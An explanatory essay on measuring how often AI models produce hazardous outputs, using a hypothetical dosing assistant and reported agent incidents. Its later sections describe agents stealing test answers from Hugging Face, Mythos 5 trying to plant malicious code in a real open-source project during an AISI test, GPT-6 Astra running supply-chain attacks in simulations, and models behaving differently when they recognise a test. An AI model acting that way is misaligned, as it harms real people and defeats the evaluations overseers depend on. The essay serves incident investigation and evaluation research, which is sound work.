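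Collections of AI incidents have the same limitation. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the cases came from published documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. This is a claim about a rate, which a list of bad cases cannot establish without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's own tests are better evidence because METR can count all the runs.

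### Objections

Leveson and Thomas would object that a single overdose can kill a patient, and they would keep the tenfold dose on their list of unsafe control actions even at a rate of 0.3%. They are right, and the clinic can choose some controls without knowing the rate. If no patient should ever take more than 10 mg of this drug, the clinic should block every higher dose, however rarely the assistant suggests one. Rates matter more for errors that no simple rule can catch, because the clinic then has to decide whether a different prompt would be enough or a pharmacist must read every reply. Where a first event could be catastrophic, a design that makes it impossible is safer than relying on a very low measured rate.

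Another objection is that the clinic owes the patient an explanation. Someone who took ten times the right dose wants to know why it happened to them, and "there was a 0.3% chance" sounds like a refusal to answer. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1978 that an improbable event can be properly explained by deriving its probability from the mechanism that produced it, then adding that it occurred. His example was the decay of a uranium nucleus, which is extremely unlikely in any short period.

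An explanation of the mechanism to the patient would include the leaflet, the temperature setting and the decision to send replies without anyone reading them first. The clinic can also say when the message went out, whether anyone noticed and how many other patients may have received a similar one. The first part of CAST already requires an account of the events in the particular case, and analyzing a rate is no reason to leave it out. Even a complete account will not explain why this patient in particular received the hazardous message, and the clinic should tell the patient so plainly.

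A company could also use a low rate to excuse a failure as bad luck, but a low rate doesn't remove anyone's responsibility, because people's decisions helped to set it. The number of failures also depends on the number of replies. At a rate of one in a million and 40,000 questions a month, the clinic would send a wrong dose about once every two years. If the developer's model did the same work for 2,000 clinics of this size, about 960 patients a year would receive a wrong dose. The company would also need many test runs to support such a low figure, and an investigator should ask to see them.

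The most important practical objection is that an apparently random error may have a fixed trigger. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which Leveson and Clark Turner later investigated. After overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the manufacturer's engineers could not at first reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator eventually found that it appeared when the operator corrected an entry on the screen quickly enough. Even an accurate rate of overdoses per thousand treatments might not have revealed this trigger.

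An average of 0.3% is ambiguous in the same way. The assistant might have a 0.3% chance of error on every question, or it might get 3 in every 1,000 questions wrong every time they are asked, perhaps those that mention a particular brand. The investigator can distinguish the two by sending the exact context from the incident 1,000 times. The assistant would give about 3 wrong doses in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The definition of propensity starts from one context because an average over many contexts could hide the trigger.

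If a hazardous output has a high rate in a given context, the investigator can change one part of the context at a time to find out what raises it. *Model Incrimination* describes a similar procedure for agents. Its researchers built six environments in which models did something worrying. They read each model's written reasoning for possible causes, then tested those causes by changing the environment. Because the reasoning may not reflect what drove the behavior, they looked for several independent experiments that supported the same cause.

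Repeating the context won't reveal a trigger that lies outside it. The developer may have routed the original request to another model version, or a tool may return errors only when it is busy, as in Ezell and colleagues' customer-support example. Unless the investigator has also reproduced the other conditions, a low rate on repetition is therefore not good evidence that chance produced the error.

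### Do probabilities belong in a safety analysis?

Leveson's own objection goes further, because she doubts that probabilities are useful for software or whole systems. The Therac-25 shows why. In a safety analysis before the accidents, the manufacturer put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no apparent justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch, changed the design, and claimed to have improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

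She argues that software errors come from design rather than wear, so a program can be completely reliable and still unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander's program, for example, would have cut the engines every time it received those signals.

She argues that analysts of whole systems leave out whatever they can't put a number on, such as poor management or a mistaken requirement. They may also multiply probabilities as if the safeguards were independent, even though a single round of cost cutting can weaken all of them. At Moerdijk, analysts would have needed the probability that the catalyst's composition would change and nobody would repeat the tests, which they probably had no way to estimate.

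Software reliability researchers have long defended probability as a reasonable way to describe program failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who set out this view in 1993, accept that a program with a design flaw will fail every time it meets the same conditions. But its users can't predict the failures, because they don't know which inputs will trigger the flaw or when those inputs will arrive.

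Littlewood and Strigini were skeptical of claims of very low failure rates. If all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, they estimate roughly an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By that reasoning, a clinic that has sent 40,000 correct replies has about a 50% chance that the next 40,000 will all be correct.

The overall rate of hazardous outputs shows what sampling adds to this dispute:

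$$R = \sum_c \pi(c) \, p(c)$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of requests that arrive with context $c$, and $p(c)$ is the propensity in that context. For a deterministic program, if $c$ includes everything that affects the result, $p(c)$ is zero or one. All the uncertainty then comes from which inputs arrive, as Littlewood and Strigini describe. For the clinic's assistant, $p(c)$ can be 0.3%, so the result remains uncertain even when the investigator knows the exact input.

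Leveson's point that software does not behave randomly therefore doesn't apply to the sampling step, which the developer made random on purpose. An investigator can estimate $p(c)$ by repeating the request, without guessing how often a hidden flaw might appear. The shares $\pi(c)$ are as uncertain as for any other software, and the next leaflet or software update can change them.

Her objection to probabilities for whole systems still applies. To estimate the chance of harm from a 0.3% chance of a wrong dose, the investigator would have to know how often patients follow a wrong instruction. That rate may change as patients come to trust the assistant. It also depends on whether the clinic keeps a telephone line open for questions, which is a management decision rather than a random event.

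A CAST investigator can use the 0.3% rate to help explain why a control was inadequate, without treating it as a measure of the system's risk. The rate describes how one component behaves, much as a chemist's measurement describes how a catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene. The investigator can compare it with what the clinic's managers believed about that behavior. If they thought wrong doses occurred once in a million replies, the investigator can ask where that figure came from and why no feedback corrected it. If they had no figure, the investigator can ask how they decided that nobody needed to read the replies.

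### METR's proposal for investigating propensities

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On July 28 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, the piece outlines the questions such an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. METR seems to use "propensities" more broadly than the definition above, to include what a model is inclined to do and why.

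METR asks whether the behavior was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and how training produced it. According to The Decoder, investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should also establish whether the agents deceived people or colluded with one another.

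Investigators need a rate to answer the question about a pattern. To find out whether the agents would have gone further, they would have to change the situation or count a more serious set of outputs as hazardous. An agent that stole test answers in this incident might have deleted files if someone had tried to stop it, but the original transcript can't show whether it would have. METR's question about training is about where the distribution came from, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause.

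To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts or copies of the environments, and to be able to interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred there. For a deeper study, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to measure their effect. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

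METR is concerned with what drove the agents, which a rate cannot establish. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes a model that caused harm by mistake from one that caused it intentionally, and proposes investigations that could support either conclusion. Two models could take hazardous actions at the same rate, one by mistake and the other intentionally, and the difference might affect what they would do in a situation nobody has tested.

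The source of the rate also matters. In its earlier assessment of internal agents at four AI companies, METR gave little weight to propensity tests or artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on real incidents, training incentives and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behavior. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An investigator who builds a test scenario after an incident therefore has to show that the scenario resembles the incident.

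The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower than METR's proposal. OpenAI set the terms, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13, according to the copy of METR's report at beSpacific (2026). The scope excluded earlier incidents from training, although they would have been the natural place to look for a pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, so the researchers could not examine why the company took at least a week to realize that its models were responsible.

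Redwood Research says the agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR says the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They could study what that model had done during the attack, but they could not run it again to measure how often it would do the same.

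## How is the rate measured after an incident?

The clinic's investigator is better placed than the researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack. If the developer still serves the model version that recommended 50 mg, and the clinic logged everything the model received, the investigator can use *resampling*, which means sending the same context many times and counting how often the model recommends a tenfold dose. This doesn't require the original seed or a record of other customers' requests, because the investigator needs to measure the rate, not reproduce the original text.

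### Drawing 2,000 fresh replies

The investigator starts by rebuilding the context. A product often adds text that nobody typed, such as today's date or a summary of earlier conversations, and it may drop old messages to save space. Developers usually report how many tokens each request contained, so the investigator can quickly check the rebuilt context against that count. If the log shows 3,412 tokens and the rebuilt context has 3,398, the rebuilt context is missing something.

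The investigator must send the request to the same *snapshot*, a fixed version of the model, not to an *alias*, a name that the developer can point at a different version. The temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens must also match the original. The seed should vary, or the investigator may get 2,000 copies of one reply. Some products store answers and return them when the same question arrives again, so the investigator has to switch that feature off.

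Before reading any new replies, the investigator writes down what counts as hazardous. The rule might count a reply if a patient who followed it would take at least 50 mg at once, so "ten 5 mg tablets" would qualify. It should also specify how to classify a reply that gives 50 mg but includes a correction a sentence later. An investigator who decides such cases after seeing the replies can push the rate up or down without noticing.

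The investigator also needs to fix the number of draws in advance. Stopping at the first error and dividing one by the number of draws gives an estimate that is far too high on average, about 1.7% for a true rate of 0.3%. A stopping rule is fine if its effect is known and the investigator chooses it beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a tool that keeps sampling where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

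The count excludes the reply that reached the patient, since the investigator noticed it only because it was wrong. Including it would barely change the measured rate with 2,000 draws, but if ten new draws contained no errors, adding it would raise the rate from 0 to 1 in 11.

### What can six errors in 2,000 support?

Suppose that six of the 2,000 fresh replies contain a tenfold dose. The estimated propensity is 0.3%, but another 2,000 draws might well produce three errors or ten, so the investigator should report an interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.11% to 0.65%. There is a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more errors if the true rate is 0.11%, and the same chance of seeing six or fewer if it is 0.65%. If 100 patients a month ask this question, the clinic can expect a reply with a tenfold dose between once every nine months and once every six weeks.

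The formula in most introductory textbooks takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It gives 0.06% to 0.54%, which is too low at both ends. If none of the 2,000 replies were bad, it would give an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that a bad reply is impossible.

For that case there is a shortcut, the *rule of three*. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ draws without an error is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no errors satisfies

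$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Had the investigator found no errors in 2,000 replies, the 95% upper limit would have been 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

| Draws | Chance of seeing no errors if the true rate is 0.3% | Upper limit on the rate if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 3% |
| 500 | 22% | 0.6% |
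| 1,000 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.15% |

An engineer who asks the model the same question 100 times, gets 100 good answers and closes the incident has learned very little about the failure rate. Those answers could also have come from a model with ten times the actual rate.

These calculations assume that the draws are independent, which is reasonable for fresh replies to one context at an ordinary temperature. At temperature 0 the replies will be nearly identical, so 2,000 of them provide much less information than 2,000 independent draws would.

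### Mistakes by the judge

A pharmacist could read 2,000 replies in a few days. For larger samples, investigators usually have another language model act as the judge. Suppose that this judge catches 90% of the wrong doses but also flags 1% of the good replies, which sounds respectable. With a true rate of 0.3%, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
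| Good reply | 19.9 | 1,974.1 | 1,994 |
| Total | 25.3 | 1,974.7 | 2,000 |

The judge flags about 1.3% of replies, more than four times the true rate, and only about a fifth of those flags are correct. With 25 flags in 2,000 replies, the exact confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate. Drawing more replies would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

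If the investigator knows the judge's error rates, there is a correction. Let $q$ be the share of replies flagged, $s$ the share of real errors that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good replies that it flags. Then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0127 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} \approx 0.003$$

The correction requires a very precise value of $f$. If the investigator believes the judge flags 1% of good replies but it actually flags 1.2%, the corrected rate is about 0.52%. If it actually flags 0.8%, the same assumption gives about 0.08%. Checking the judge on 1,000 good replies wouldn't be enough, because 10 false flags in 1,000 is consistent with a value of $f$ anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

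When the rate is low, it is better for a pharmacist to read every reply the judge flags. That means reading 25 replies instead of 2,000, and it removes the false alarms, so the judge can be set to flag generously. The judge may still miss some errors. To estimate what share it misses, the investigator can add replies with known wrong doses to the pile and count how many the judge flags, though made-up errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

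Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a natural version of this check when it searched its own records for security incidents. A first scan picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed 9.2 million of them. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test, because a judge that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

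A judge that works on one model may also do worse on the next. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a report on an AISI test of an OpenAI model, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges, refined the judges' instructions and had people check the results. Their tools still sometimes missed places where GPT-6 Astra wrote that its surroundings were simulated, because its reasoning read very differently from that of earlier models.

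### Rates too low to sample

If the clinic's rate were one in a million, 2,000 samples would almost certainly contain no instances of the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is well below one over the number of samples, the count is nearly always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

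The easiest improvement is possible when the developer shares token probabilities. The investigator generates each reply up to the dose, records the probability of a wrong dose at that point, and averages these probabilities over all the draws. This gives an estimate even if no draw produces a wrong dose. The average will still be too low if most wrong doses follow some unusual earlier wording that none of the draws contained.

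Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts. They estimate the probability of the unwanted behavior for each prompt in a test set and look at how the highest of these grows as the set gets larger. On a suitable scale, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, the growth is roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. In practice this means that every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by about the same factor. With invented numbers for the clinic, where the factor is two thirds:

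| Number of different questions | Highest propensity among them | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 4.1 |

The model would look very safe here in a test of 100 questions, but the clinic's monthly traffic would include questions that go wrong more than 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts remained accurate over as much as a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. However, the trend is based on the test prompts, so it won't predict failures unlike anything in the test set, such as a new brand name confusing the model in an unfamiliar way.

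Wu and Hilton study a narrower problem, estimating the chance that a particular token is a model's top-scoring next token when prompts come from a known distribution. One of their methods, *importance sampling*, looks for the kind of prompt that produces the rare token, samples it more often than it naturally occurs, and gives each hit a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose that one question in 10,000 mentions two drugs with similar names, and the clinic's investigator makes such questions half of a 2,000-question test. Each hit among them counts as 0.0002 of a hit. Ten hits give an estimated rate of 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in a million.

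That figure covers only the errors the investigator knew where to look for. The other 1,000 draws used ordinary questions and produced no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate among ordinary questions could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the estimate.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six successive levels, each with a 10% chance. The software keeps the prompts that come closest to producing the target token, generates more like them, repeats this at each level, and then multiplies the chances together. The paper also proposes a way of scoring the estimates, since one that is too low can hide a real failure and one that is too high wastes auditors'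 time. Like Wu and Hilton's method, it targets a single token, whereas a tenfold dose can be worded in many ways and a harmful run by an agent may take hundreds of steps.

In 1993, long before language models, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish that life-critical software was as reliable as required. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli added that running several independently written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion, also in 1993.

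Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a reply takes seconds and a developer can generate thousands at once. A developer can therefore generate three million replies, enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. But if the judge flags 1% of good replies, the pharmacist would have to review about 30,000 of them, and the result would apply only to the context tested. A claim of one in a billion for a dosing assistant would have to rest on a control that makes the wrong dose impossible to send, rather than on counting replies.

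### AISI's 122 runs

Evaluators usually run agents far fewer times, because each run takes longer and costs more. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which AISI gave agents based on seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents had real internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

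Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of those ten runs down to Mythos 5. The intervals here treat each run as an independent draw:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

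Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The instructions were also misconfigured in some runs, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The five other models showed no misbehavior, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would have a 7.5% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs, so these results do not show that any of the five has a low rate.

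AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in the single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of runs is the better basis for a rate, because one action in a run tends to lead to another.

According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI catalogued the violations afterward. Deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code would count as a violation under any sensible definition, but the total also depends on which milder actions the reviewers counted. AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how often agents would act this way in other settings, because the events were few and the test conditions unusual.

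### Resampling from the middle of a run

To learn more about the attempted attack, investigators started new runs from partway through the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic did this from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

So although AISI describes the attack in only one of Mythos 5's 43 complete runs, it was very likely once a run had reached that point. Both rates are propensities, but for different contexts. Similarly, "50 mg" in the clinic's reply becomes almost certain once the model has written "ten 5 mg tablets". An investigator who reports a rate for an agent should always give the starting point. Resampling from several points in turn can also show where the rate jumps, which is a good place to look for a missing control.

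In AISI's own study of the transcript, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary from just before the attack, of the kind an agent writes when its context gets too long. They edited it and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while software without internet access simulated the tool results. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (exact interval about 3% to 31%). The instruction greatly reduced the attack rate, but the result does not show that it was enough.

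They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With enough edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking when the task resumed. Asking a model what it would do could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the rate.

### The simulated supply-chain test

Souly and colleagues built a test with no real targets. A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a hard cybersecurity challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access happens to be on. Other language models simulated all output from the agent's tools. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time, with OpenAI's filters off. They counted the runs that reached the most serious stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise.

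Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues consider these lower bounds, because some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage of the attack.

The researchers set aside the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra and used the other 90 to measure its behavior more widely. They ran each scenario five times, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about scenarios in general. The margin of error on the 29.2% rate is about 4 percentage points if all the runs are independent and about 9 if the five runs of each scenario always end the same way. Neither margin is large enough to explain the gap between the two newer models. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is harder to interpret because it comes from a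 smaller set of scenarios. If that set had 50 runs, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

On the ten most provocative scenarios, GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. With one added line, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. The scenarios were picked because they bring out the behavior, so neither rate is an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

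The simulation's replies also affected the results. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the measured rate is for an agent running without supervision, as many but not all agents do.

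### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if something in its context suggests a test. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which it recognizes one. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = r \, p_{\text{test}} + (1 - r) \, p_{\text{real}}$$

where $p_{\text{test}}$ is its rate of hazardous behavior when it recognizes the test and $p_{\text{real}}$ is its rate when it does not. Suppose that $r$ is 60% and $p_{\text{real}}$ is 30%. If recognition makes the model careful and $p_{\text{test}}$ is 5%, the investigator will measure 15%. If recognition makes it reckless, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is 45%, the investigator will measure 39%.

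AISI has seen signs that recognizing a simulation can either raise or lower a model's rate of misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra sometimes cited the simulation as its reason for going outside the limits, and Souly and colleagues think this may account for part of its higher rate. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their study of the July transcript because it recognized the simulation too often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in that study. Its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, and models that notice this generally hold back. A newer model's lower rate may therefore partly reflect a better ability to recognize tests.

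Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because signs of a test could influence a model without it writing about them. OpenAI notes that its measure of a related behavior, in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored, covers only what the model writes in its reasoning. The reason a model states may also be an excuse. GPT-6 Astra once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

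A model can also wrongly believe it is in a test. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has recognized the simulation. That seems right for deciding whether a hazard exists, but 29.2% is still not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real projects.

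More realistic simulations reduce the bias. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools for details it tended to get wrong, and let it redo a tool result when the tested agent spotted a mistake. If the clinic's investigator rebuilds the original context exactly, the model has no way to detect that the patient is no longer there, so recognizing a test cannot bias the 0.3%. That bias becomes possible again when the investigator writes new questions to learn how the assistant behaves with other patients.

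## Over which situations should the rate be taken?

The investigator measured the 0.3% rate in a single context, which included this patient's wording, the date and the leaflet for another drug. No other patient's context will be exactly the same. To estimate the rate for other patients, the investigator has to decide which contexts are similar enough to count together, and the rate can change a great deal depending on that decision.

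Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. In the nineteenth century, John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with tuberculosis have different survival rates, so the estimate depends on which group is used. Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a language model, that class is the single context from the incident, because the investigator can sample it thousands of times, but that context will never occur again in use.

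Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major account of probability faces this problem, including the propensity account. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that a wrong dose has a chance only relative to a particular class of situations. The formula for propensity is already conditional in this way, on the context, the model version and the settings. This makes clear what each number means, but the clinic still has to choose which one to act on.

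### From one question to all traffic

In the earlier invented figures, the risk is 0.3% for dosing questions that arrive with a leaflet for another drug and 0.09% for the rest. Suppose the assistant also answers 60,000 questions a month about appointments and opening hours, which never involve a dose.

| Situation class | Requests a month | Expected wrong doses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question from the incident, with the leaflet | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
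| All dosing questions with another drug's leaflet | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| All dosing questions | 40,000 | 38 | 0.095% |
| All requests | 100,000 | 38 | 0.038% |

Including the appointment questions cuts the rate by more than half without making any patient safer. A company can always lower its rate by adding harmless traffic like this.

The first row already covers more than the exact context, since 100 patients won't use identical words. Whether paraphrases share the 0.3% rate needs testing, because small differences in context can matter a lot. When Anthropic reran part of a cybersecurity exercise with its Mythos 5 model, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An average over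 all runs with a scope reminder would depend on how many of each kind the researchers happened to include.

The rate also depends on whether we count replies or conversations. Suppose that the assistant gives 40,000 replies in 5,000 conversations of eight replies each, and 120 replies contain a wrong dose. If the errors are independent, they affect about 119 conversations, or 2.4%. But a model that has written "50 mg" once tends to repeat it. If each affected conversation contains four wrong replies, only 30 conversations are affected, or 0.6%. The rate per reply is 0.3% in both cases. A patient who reads the same wrong dose four times is one patient at risk, so the clinic should count conversations.

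For agents, the rate also depends on how long a run lasts. In another exercise, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into the systems of real organizations and stopped when it recognized a company's name. Anthropic reran the exercise from that point for up to ten actions, and the model stopped in 5.5% of the reruns. If the model had the same 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, 43% of runs would have stopped after 100 actions and about 90% after 400. If runs that continued past the first ten actions never stopped, the figure would stay near 5.5% however long the runs lasted. Anthropic raises both possibilities and is unsure which is more likely.

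### An average can hide a hot spot

Two assistants could each have an average error rate of 0.3% over all 40,000 dosing questions. The first has a 0.3% chance of error on every question. The second has a 30% chance of error on 1% of the questions and never makes this mistake on the others. Each sends about 120 wrong doses a month.

The two assistants pose very different risks to a patient who asks the same question every month. Over a year, the first has about a 3.5% chance of giving that patient at least one wrong dose. With the second, almost all patients face no risk, but a patient whose question falls in the bad 1% is nearly certain to get a wrong dose during the year.

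The two assistants also need different repairs. The first has no trigger to find, so the clinic can lower the temperature, check every reply automatically, or pay a pharmacist to read all 40,000. With the second, a pharmacist could read just the 400 risky replies, or the clinic could remove whatever those questions have in common. This works only if software can recognize a risky question before the reply goes out. Questions with another drug's leaflet attached are therefore a usable class, but questions that confuse the model are one only if the confusion leaves a sign the software can detect.

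Sending 2,000 different questions once each won't distinguish the two assistants. The investigator should expect six errors from either. The difference appears on sending each question that went wrong another 20 times:

| | 0.3% on every question | 30% on one question in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from 2,000 different questions, sent once each | about 6 | about 6 |
| Errors per failed question, on sending it 20 more times | about 0.06 | about 6 |

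Spending the same budget on 100 questions sent 20 times each would be a mistake, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would come from the risky 1%. The investigator would then conclude that the second assistant was safe.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the investigator takes $n$ draws in total, with $m$ from each context, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two draws from the same context, the draws are worth about

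$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the first assistant $\rho$ is zero, so all 2,000 draws count. For the second it is about 0.3, and 2,000 draws in groups of 20 are worth only about 300. Anthropic notes the same limitation in its own study, where it paused Mythos 5's transcript at various points to ask about possible harm. Collecting more answers at the same points would barely have improved its precision, because those answers correlate so strongly.

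Two thousand replies to the incident's exact context are therefore worth little more than one example as evidence about dosing questions in general.

After finding a few errors, an investigator can always describe a class that includes them all, such as questions about small tablets that mention a spouse. With six errors and dozens of features to choose from, some feature will match them by chance. The investigator should therefore write down the suspected class, collect new questions that belong to it, and measure the error rate on those.

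### One report, but 120 expected errors

If the incident's 0.3% rate applied to every dosing question, the clinic would send about 120 wrong doses a month, but it has heard about only one. Either patients failed to notice or report nearly all the errors, or the question in this incident is riskier than most.

With 120 errors a month, the chance of receiving at most one report is above 5% only if patients report fewer than about 4% of errors. That reporting rate seems low for an instruction to swallow ten tablets, but quite possible for an instruction to take one tablet of the wrong strength. If only this question were risky, the 100 people who ask it each month would together receive about one wrong dose every three months, and a single report would be unsurprising.

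The quickest way to find out whether the problem is widespread is to search the replies the clinic has already sent. Software can pull out every reply that names a dose above the normal maximum, and a pharmacist can check those. About 120 confirmed errors would mean the problem is widespread. One or two would mean something about this context is unusual, and the investigator should change parts of it to find out what.

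If the clinic kept the questions but not the replies, the investigator can choose 2,000 questions at random and send each one to the same model snapshot again. If the error rate is 0.3% for every question, about six errors should turn up. The choice has to be random because questions picked for their resemblance to the incident would make the errors look more common than they are.

If a search found 120 errors, the investigator could also calculate the reporting rate, which would be under 1%. If the managers relied on complaints to judge whether the assistant was safe, they were getting almost no feedback, and an investigator using CAST should treat that as a flaw in the control structure.

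### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how much the choice of denominator can change the rate calculated from a single count. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood researchers mentioned earlier (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstruct the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages.

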